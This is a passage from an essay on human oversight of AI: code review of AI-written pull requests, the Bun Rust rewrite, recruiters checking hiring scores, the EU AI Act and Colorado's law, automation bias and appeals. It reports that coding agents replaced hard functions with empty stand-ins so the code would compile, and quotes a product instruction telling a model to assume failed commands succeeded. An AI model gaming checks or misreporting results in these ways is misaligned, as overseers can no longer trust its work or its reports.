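They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and the interruption figures could be an early sign of it.

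On prompts, Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic both want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues propose, for example, that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole. They disagree with Anthropic about how much should be left for people to do. Anthropic thinks it is enough for users to be able to intervene when it matters, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that someone can still do so after an hour of not intervening.

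### What happens when colleagues do the checking

In companies, a programmer and a colleague usually both check an agent's work. The programmer submits the changes as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that the colleague can examine before they are merged into the shared code. This gives the colleague more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were each writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

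| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares cover the same months as the volume figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11% ≈ 9).

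He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, which raised the share left unmerged from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

The missing human reviews may have been catching faults even if the revert rate didn't rise, because developers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests are faulty. Careful reviewers stop 60 of the faulty ones, and developers later notice and revert half of the remaining 40, which leaves 20 unnoticed faults. Now suppose hurried reviewers stop only 20, and developers who know the code less well notice and revert a quarter of the remaining 80, which leaves 60 unnoticed faults. Both cases have 20 reverts, a rate of about 2%.

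Reverts would also stay flat if the AI reviewers caught as much as people used to, or if the new code had fewer faults. The figure is good evidence against a surge of obvious breakage, which is roughly how He and colleagues interpret it, but it is weak evidence about the quality of review. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes address old faults or new ones. They checked whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, and found no significant difference.

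Review is uneven in open-source projects too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review. Among these, the ones from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect people who know the code least to need the most checking. Human-only work showed the opposite pattern.

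### Half a million lines in eleven days

At some point, users can no longer read the code their AI agents write. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release Anthropic model in May 2026 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust.

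The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. That is about 48,700 lines a day. Someone reading for eight hours a day would have to get through 100 lines a minute, and the finished change actually added over a million lines. Sumner couldn't have read it all, so other checks had to carry most of the oversight:

- Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each of which checks that the program does something it should. The tests were in TypeScript, a separate language, so they could run on the new version as well as the old. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and eventually the tests passed on all six platforms.
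- The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many kinds of memory error. At one stage it produced about 16,000 error messages, which the agents used as a to-do list.
- At least two AI reviewers examined each change. They saw the change without its author's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One caught code that compiled cleanly but would have released the same piece of memory twice.

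Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files, and then mostly watched the process. When agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions. He also told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. This is oversight in what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer, and it required an engineer who knew Bun well enough to recognise a suspicious pattern in a large volume of output.

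Tests only cover what someone thought to test. The same suite ran on every change to the Zig version, which still had crashes and memory leaks, and these were why Sumner wanted to leave Zig. Rust prevents many of these faults, but the new code still contained sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker. The AI reviewers may also have missed the same kinds of errors as the AI author, since both were versions of Claude.

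Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it did use the Rust version. The lack of notice, like the flat revert rate, suggests that nothing broke conspicuously. But Bun was also an unusually good candidate, because the old program defined the right answer for almost every case, and most tasks that people give to agents don't come with a million test assertions to check the work.

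### Users without technical skill

The charity's manager has no tests for her donor list, but she knows that the father and son are two people, information the agent lacks. Anthropic's study of expertise suggests that such knowledge matters more than the ability to code. It rated users on how well they understood the task, so an accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script must enforce. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

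These results are encouraging for the manager, but they measure whether users got what they wanted, not whether they caught problems. A user's confirmation can count as evidence of success, even if the user confirms that a script works without knowing that it leaves donors' addresses on a public server. An AI model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. It judged success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session might have raised both ratings.

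Most AI products have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that even expert users normally can't see. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,249 such instructions from 88 commercial products and sorted them into those that protect users and those that work against them. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 24% covered all eight of the areas examined, which include privacy, truthfulness and safe actions. About 40% had at least one instruction that worked against users. One told the model that if a command didn't produce the expected output, it should "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed". A user supervising that model would have no reason to doubt its report that the command had worked.

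AISPA serves users, but experts carry it out with the help of a language model. It could help the manager choose a product, but not decide on a particular command. Because Lin and colleagues examine the text of instructions, their results don't show how often a product acts on a bad instruction.

WeAudit, a tool from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, lets users audit generative AI by comparing outputs, discussing them with other users and reporting possible harms to developers. This suits problems that are hard to see in a single output. One image of a nurse as a woman doesn't show that an image generator is biased, but fifty such images side by side can reveal a pattern. People who have experienced a stereotype may spot it sooner than an engineer would. A wrongly merged donor record is harder to find this way, because it exists in one charity's files and only someone who knows the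 family would recognise the mistake.

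## Employees who review AI decisions for an organisation

Employees who review AI decisions rarely have the freedom of the charity's office manager, who chose her own agent, set its permissions and could take all afternoon to check its work. Their employer picks the system and decides what appears on their screens, how many cases they review and whether they can change a result.

### One rejected applicant

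Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen 200 applications for a warehouse supervisor's job. The system scores one applicant 41 out of 100 and recommends rejecting him. A recruiter has to confirm or overrule the recommendation before the company emails the applicant.

For example, a recruiter reviewing an AI system's score for a job applicant sees the score, his CV and a short explanation, "gap in employment". She doesn't see that he spent the gap running a relative's shop, because the application form had no space for it. She also sees one file at a time, so she may notice an odd score but not that the system marks down everyone who took time off to look after children.

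Suppose an employee has six hours to review an AI system's decisions on 200 applications, which is less than two minutes each. Agreeing with the system takes one click. To disagree, she has to write a justification and get her manager's approval, which takes ten minutes. Twelve disagreements would take up two of her six hours.

An employee who reviews an AI hiring system's decisions can move an applicant with an employment gap to the interview list, but she can't change how the system treats gaps or switch it off. If she thinks this is unfair, she can email the team that runs the software, but the next applicant with a gap will still lose points.

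Disagreeing with the system is also risky for the recruiter. If she puts the applicant through and he turns out to be bad at the job, the override can be traced to her. If she confirms a wrong rejection, probably nobody will know, because the company doesn't find out how rejected applicants would have done. A recruiter who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore agree with the system even when she has doubts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers this problem in its principles for designing oversight, where it states that reviewers have authority only if overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers when their employer measures them by output. It also recommends training people on cases the system is known to have got wrong.

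Once she clicks, the applicant gets his rejection. Unless he complains, nobody will look at his file again.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring as high-risk and splits the responsibility for overseeing them. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has to make oversight possible. The recruiter's employer, which uses the system, has to assign people to oversee it.

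The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable reviewers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

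The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the operator's duties. Reviewers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The operator must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or inform decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the operator has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

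Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a ratio of reviewers to decisions, and Article 26 leaves the operator free to organise its own resources. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

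The Act arguably covers time indirectly. A reviewer with two seconds per case can't "duly monitor" anything, so it seems her employer hasn't given her the necessary support. But the recruiter has nearly two minutes, and an inspector would have no official figure to compare this with. The Act asks the Commission for guidelines on applying both articles, and these could be more specific. For now, many companies use an organisation chart as evidence that they meet Article 26, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, though a chart doesn't show that the recruiter has 200 applications to review by the end of the day.

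The recruiter's employer doesn't have to comply yet anyway. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but postponed them. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
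| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, not just individual copies, so an employer could start using a hiring system in 2029 without these duties if the provider first sold that model before December 2027 and has not changed its design since. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

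The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and has applied since February 2025. Providers and operators used to have to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they needn't guarantee any specific level for any individual. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that they face less risk if an employee knows too little. An employer could probably meet the new duty by offering a suitable course, even if the recruiter learned little from it. The change matters for all staff until Article 26 applies. After that, reviewers of high-risk systems will still need the necessary competence and training, so the change will matter most for staff who work with other systems.

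### A duty on the wrong company

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although several of its known causes, including workload, training and the social environment, are under the operator's control. The provider of the hiring system can improve the screen and the instructions, but it can't reduce the number of applications the recruiter has to review.

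They also worry that providers will only add a warning to meet the duty. They argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, and that operators plausibly share the duty because Article 26 calls for competence and support. A provider might also overcorrect and design a screen that encourages people to override sound outputs. Those errors would harm the operator and the people affected.

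Either duty would be hard to enforce. A single wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, since people make mistakes for many reasons, and re-creating the job as an experiment takes a lot of time and money. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will mostly have to rely on experts who examine the records, including the time stamps. If the recruiter confirmed 200 rejections at three-second intervals, an expert could fairly safely infer automation bias.

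The right decision may also be unclear. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% fairness threshold the provider chose. A reviewer may still consider the selection fair, and inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the reviewer lets the result stand, an outsider can't easily tell whether she deferred to the system or made a defensible judgement.

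### Seconds per claim and cars per person

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it helped the company pay claims faster, and that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. But patients can still face a bill when an insurer refuses to pay for care they have already had. Cigna's reply also doesn't explain what a doctor contributes in 1.2 seconds. If the software only checks whether a procedure matches a diagnosis on a list, a doctor may have little to add, but then it would be more accurate to call the decision automated.

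Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help driverless cars that can't work out what to do, for instance at a closed lane. People usually describe the assistants' workload as a number of cars per assistant. This isn't comparable with Cigna's seconds per claim, because the time available for each request also depends on how often the cars ask for help. An assistant responsible for 40 cars would get 10 requests an hour, with 6 minutes for each, if each car asked once every four hours. If each car asked twice an hour, the assistant would get 80 requests an hour, with 45 seconds for each.

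Even if a robotaxi company published its time per request, the figure would not be directly comparable with Cigna's time per claim, because the jobs differ. A remote assistant must respond quickly when a car is blocking a junction, whereas a claim can wait until the next day. A power cut that disables the traffic lights might also make dozens of cars request help at once. The assistant depends on the car to detect that it needs help, and gets no request if the car misjudges a situation with complete confidence. Cigna's doctors received every refusal and could, with enough time, have found errors that the software had not flagged.

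### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. This is a problem for the recruiter's employer, whose procedure makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. It is one of the easier problems to fix, because the employer could drop the manager's approval or ask for a short reason whether the recruiter agrees or disagrees.

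People seem to show less automation bias when doing their own job than when labelling data for an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. In the studies that did find it among such experts, it was much weaker.

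There are so few studies that the pattern could have other causes, such as easier tasks. AI systems can mislead experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a task closer to an office job. A default judgment is a court ruling in favour of the person suing, often a company collecting a debt, because the other side never responded. Since nobody is there to dispute the claim, someone has to check that the paperwork supports it. The study compared reviewers with and without AI help on seven requirements. AI helped most with checking when the debtor last paid and whether the debt was too old to sue over, which reviewers without help got right 78% of the time and those with help got right roughly nine percentage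 points more often. Reviewers without help were already right 97% of the time about whether the file contained a proper sworn declaration, and AI help added only a point or two.

When the AI was wrong, however, reviewers who saw its advice tended to do slightly worse than those who didn't. AI help can improve the overall result while making people worse at catching the AI's own errors. These invented figures for 1,000 checks, of which the AI gets 50 wrong, show how:

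| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right (950 checks) | 830 | 915 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (50 checks) | 30 | 25 |
| Total correct | 860 | 940 |

Decisions are more accurate overall in the right-hand column, but reviewers catch only half of the AI's mistakes, down from 60%. That is a worse result for a court that employs reviewers to protect people from those mistakes, and an employer that reports only overall accuracy wouldn't notice it.

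Research on risk scores in criminal justice has compared the predictions of people using software with those of the software alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory experiment in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. In another experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. The first experiment supports removing the people if only accuracy matters, but a judge also has to decide what would be just, which predictive accuracy doesn't measure.

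In a trial with real judges, those who saw the recommendations of a risk tool called the PSA followed them 70% of the time. That figure doesn't measure automation bias, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool. Other studies found that judges often overrode the advice, and one found that some judges did better than the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. An employer that measures its reviewers only in the first month could therefore misjudge how they will behave later.

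### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to do at least part of the task without the AI, or she has nothing to compare its output with. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines whether routine use of AI weakens this ability in doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy.

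Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study took place at four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022, and that the centres started using AI routinely in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after this change. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000.

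The main objection is that the study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed when the doctors started using AI could have caused the drop. The doctors might have been busier, for example, or the patients who had colonoscopies without AI might have been at lower risk. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone is responsible. Budzyń and colleagues also stress the limits of an observational study, according to a media release on Scimex.

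The patients' age and sex probably don't explain the drop in adenoma detection, though both matter a lot. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The raw detection rates imply that the odds after AI was introduced were about 0.73 times the odds before. The figure was 0.69 in an analysis that included age and sex, so the drop became slightly larger. That analysis can't rule out the effects of differences that nobody recorded.

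The study also ended only a few months after the centres introduced AI, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and become less watchful when it was off. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Habits of attention may be easier to restore than skills, for instance by having doctors regularly work without AI.

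However, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is on, so a hospital may still benefit overall from using it. The possible loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable, or when it misses a growth that the doctor would once have seen.

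### Can oversight justify using a flawed tool?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), concludes from evidence of this kind that governments shouldn't rely on reviewers as they do. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision, so it doesn't have to fix the tool or explain why it uses one at all.

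Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show that using it is appropriate, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. If the provider of a hiring system can't stop it from penalising parents, the recruiter who reviews its decisions becomes the safeguard, even though she can't see that pattern.

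Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful, though they agree that oversight can easily fail and can introduce errors of its own, and they cite Green's point that it may sometimes be beyond human ability. They propose adding more layers of oversight. When doctors use AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, for instance, a senior radiologist audits their diagnoses and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance over time.

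The recruiter's employer could do something similar by having a second person compare rejection rates for parents and other applicants each month. But an employer that bought the system to save money on recruiters may not want to pay for this.

Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they differ on what should happen without it. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do when effective oversight is impossible or impractical, while Green argues that an agency without evidence shouldn't use the tool. Green has a strong case, since an operator can test its reviewers on old cases with known errors before the system affects anyone. The experiments also suggest that reviewers will let through many of a bad tool's mistakes, so having reviewers is a poor reason to accept a tool that would be unacceptable without them.

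Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to check because it depends on whether agencies would drop their flawed tools if they couldn't point to a reviewer. If they kept the tools anyway, removing the reviewer would leave people worse off.

### Who takes the blame

Reviewers can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

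One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts blamed the operators, who didn't realise that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had told the valve to close, not whether it had closed.

The recruiter is in a similar position. If a court finds that the company discriminated against parents, the records will show that she confirmed the rejections. But her name in the log doesn't show that she understood the system or could influence it. The log might help her if it also shows that she had only six hours to review 200 applications.

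Reviewers do sometimes deserve blame. If the recruiter had plenty of time, recognised that a rejection was wrong and confirmed it to avoid the paperwork, she is partly responsible, even though her employer made the paperwork tedious. One way to tell whether a reviewer is to blame for missing an error is to give the same files, screen and time limit to several other competent recruiters. If most of them miss it too, the fault lies mainly with how the employer set up the job.

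## People who appeal a decision made about them

The man with the gap in his CV gets a rejection email from the company. To have the decision corrected, he has to learn that software scored him, understand what counted against him, decide that an appeal is worth the trouble, send it in time, wait for an answer and check that the company acts on it.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public policy, call this kind of effort administrative burden. Their book *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides it into three costs. Learning costs are the time and effort people spend finding out what they are entitled to and how to get it. Compliance costs include forms, documents, fees and hours on hold. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control. Herd and Moynihan write about people's dealings with government, and argue that politicians sometimes create burdens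 on purpose to limit a programme without openly cutting it. An insurer that saves money when patients don't appeal has a similar motive, although a confusing form doesn't prove that the confusion was intended.

### Where people give up

The applicant's rejection email doesn't mention a scoring system, so he may assume that a recruiter read his CV and preferred someone else. Few people would think of appealing that. Even governments with a constitutional duty to provide a fair process can fail at this stage. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, about US states that used algorithms without telling people of a decision, explaining it adequately or saying how to appeal.

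Suppose he asks and learns that the reason was "gap in employment". Lyons and colleagues describe tools that some researchers have built to list what a person could change to get a different result from the model, such as another two years of continuous work. Such a list is useful for his next application, but it assumes that the model was right about him. To challenge the rejection, he needs to know which data the system used, so that he can point out that the form had no space for the months he spent running a relative's shop.

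A rejected job applicant has to decide whether to appeal. He doesn't know how often appeals succeed, and he would be arguing with a company he hopes will employ him. He might worry about getting a reputation as a difficult applicant, or not want to think about the rejection any more. A patient who is refused treatment has more to gain from an appeal, but may be too ill to make one.

If he appeals, he has to prove that he ran the shop, perhaps with tax records and a letter from his relative. A lawyer or union could help, if he has one. Any deadline still applies while he looks for the papers.

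While he waits, the company may hire someone else. It could then agree that he deserved an interview and still have no job to offer him. Even if his appeal succeeds quickly, he might get the same low score when he applies again next year.

A person must get through four steps to file an appeal: learning about the AI, understanding the reason for the decision, deciding to appeal and filing in time. In an invented example where 60% of the people who reach each step get past it, about 13% of those rejected will file (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If better notices raise the share who learn about the AI to 90%, about 19% will file. Removing one obstacle may therefore achieve little while the other three remain. Some people drop out because they read the explanation and conclude that the decision was right.

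### Notice that nobody can demand

Governments have found it easier to keep track of their own AI systems than to give people a way to challenge them. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 AI policy documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state. They checked whether each policy gives an affected person a right or only gives an agency a duty.

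North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems direct agencies to notify people whom a system may affect. But the rules create no right enforceable against the state, so a claimant can't use them to make a benefits office tell her about its software. Gaikwad and colleagues also found no AI-specific right in effect to challenge or correct the state's AI-assisted decisions. An advisory plan that the state published in July 2026 recommends that agencies disclose the use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027.

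The claimant can still appeal a benefits decision in the ordinary way, first at a county hearing, then at a state hearing, then in the courts. She can look at her case file when she appeals, but if she doesn't know that software was involved, she has little reason to ask about it. She might spend the hearing proving that her income is below the limit when the problem is that the software matched her to another person's pay records.

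Council members gave practical reasons for the order of events. The governor can order agencies to list their systems, and an existing office can keep the list. But a right people can enforce in court needs a law, and a complaints process needs staff. One member said the people who would have to carry out the plan were already overwhelmed.

The finding about notice applies only to North Carolina, which supplied 31 of the 49 documents. Each of the other 18 states supplied a single report, which can't show what other rules that state has. Gaikwad and colleagues also didn't interview residents, so their study shows what a claimant could do on paper, not how claimants fare. An agency may obey its duty to give notice even though no claimant can enforce it.

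However, such a duty is easy to withdraw. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to give people notice, a chance to opt out, human review and an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out. People can therefore appeal a federal decision without having been told that AI influenced it.

### Rights to an explanation and a review

Legislators in the EU and Colorado have given people rights concerning decisions made about them, but the rights differ in which decisions they cover and what a person can ask for.

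| Law | What it covers | What the person can do | What it doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision | Help when a person has a real say in the decision |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Suspected breaches of the Act | Complain to a national authority | A ruling on their own case |
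| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with similar effects based on most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists | Get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A review of the decision |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Important decisions that a system materially influences, for example in hiring, housing or lending | Get notice, an explanation, corrected data and, within limits, human review | A right to sue under the Act |

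Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when the person consents or a contract requires it, but it must let the person contest the result. Lyons and colleagues say that official guidance seems to call for a review by the organisation that made the decision, but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

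The rejected applicant may not qualify, because a recruiter confirmed his score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled on credit scores from a German company, SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The applicant could argue that his recruiter relied on the software in the same way. Evidence that she almost never overrules it would help him, but only the company knows how often she does.

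Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions that a person helped make. It entitles the applicant to an explanation that he could use elsewhere, such as in a discrimination claim, but it doesn't require the company to reconsider. He can also complain under Article 85. The authority must take his complaint into account when it monitors companies, but this may not help his application. The Act's main duties for high-risk hiring systems don't apply until December 2027, so both articles may be of little use to him before then.

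### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado law would, in theory, give the applicant more help. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. An employer covered by the law must tell applicants that it uses such a system, although a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe in plain language what part the system played and tell the applicant how to request more information and exercise his rights. He can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data it used.

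He can also have wrong data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. If the system recorded his dates of employment incorrectly, the employer has to fix them. If the dates are right and the system drew an unfair conclusion from them, he has to rely on the human review.

Under the Act's definition of that review, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. She must also consider the relevant available evidence and not default to the system's output. This review would be much better than the recruiter's two-minute check, but it would only benefit applicants who ask for it.

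The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". On 19 November the state adopted rules listing the factors that determine this, including the possible harm to the person, the cost of a review and whether qualified staff are available, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. This protection is important because an applicant could hardly prove what a review would cost. But a large employer may well have figures showing that it can't afford to reconsider thousands of rejections, and an applicant who disagrees can't ask a court to enforce the Act.

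Only the state's attorney general can do that. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general normally has to give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. The legislature's budget for this work assumes 0.4 of a full-time employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, he complains that this promise isn't binding and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. An applicant has the opposite worry, that the state won't act on one ignored request for a review because it is unlikely to count as egregious. The applicant can still sue under existing laws, such as anti-discrimination laws, but an employment gap isn't in itself a protected characteristic.

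Enforcement might not start in January, because the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI might not file.

The Act also leaves out many people with a lot at stake. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the state's Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. The Act also largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except as employers. HIPAA covers most doctors and health insurers, so a patient in Magnuson's position would gain little from the Act.

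SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 law that Colorado never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new Act drops the old one's extensive requirements for risk management and impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's likely harms. It requires notices and explanations instead. The firm calls the old requirements burdensome, and they would certainly have cost companies money.

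The change shifts work from companies to the people they reject. Suppose 30 of the 200 applicants for the warehouse job have gaps in their CVs, and the system marks down all 30. An impact assessment could reveal this before any of them applies. Under the new Act, each of them gets a separate explanation and has no way of knowing about the other 29. If three of them ask for a review, the company can interview those three and leave the scoring as it is. A company that assesses the impact of its own product may not look very hard. But appeals are a poor replacement for impact assessments, because an applicant can dispute his own score but can't see what the system does to everyone else.

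### What happens to refused medical requests

US health insurance provides some of the best figures on how many people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to government-run Medicare, and nearly all their members need prior authorization, the insurer's approval in advance, for some care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the records that insurers must send to the government.

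In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals (11.5%), and insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 (80.7% of those appealed). Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of all refusals, at least in part. Of the refusals that stood, about 3.6 million were never appealed, and only about 90,000 were upheld on appeal.

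The data cover all refusals, and the government doesn't currently collect separate figures for decisions involving AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

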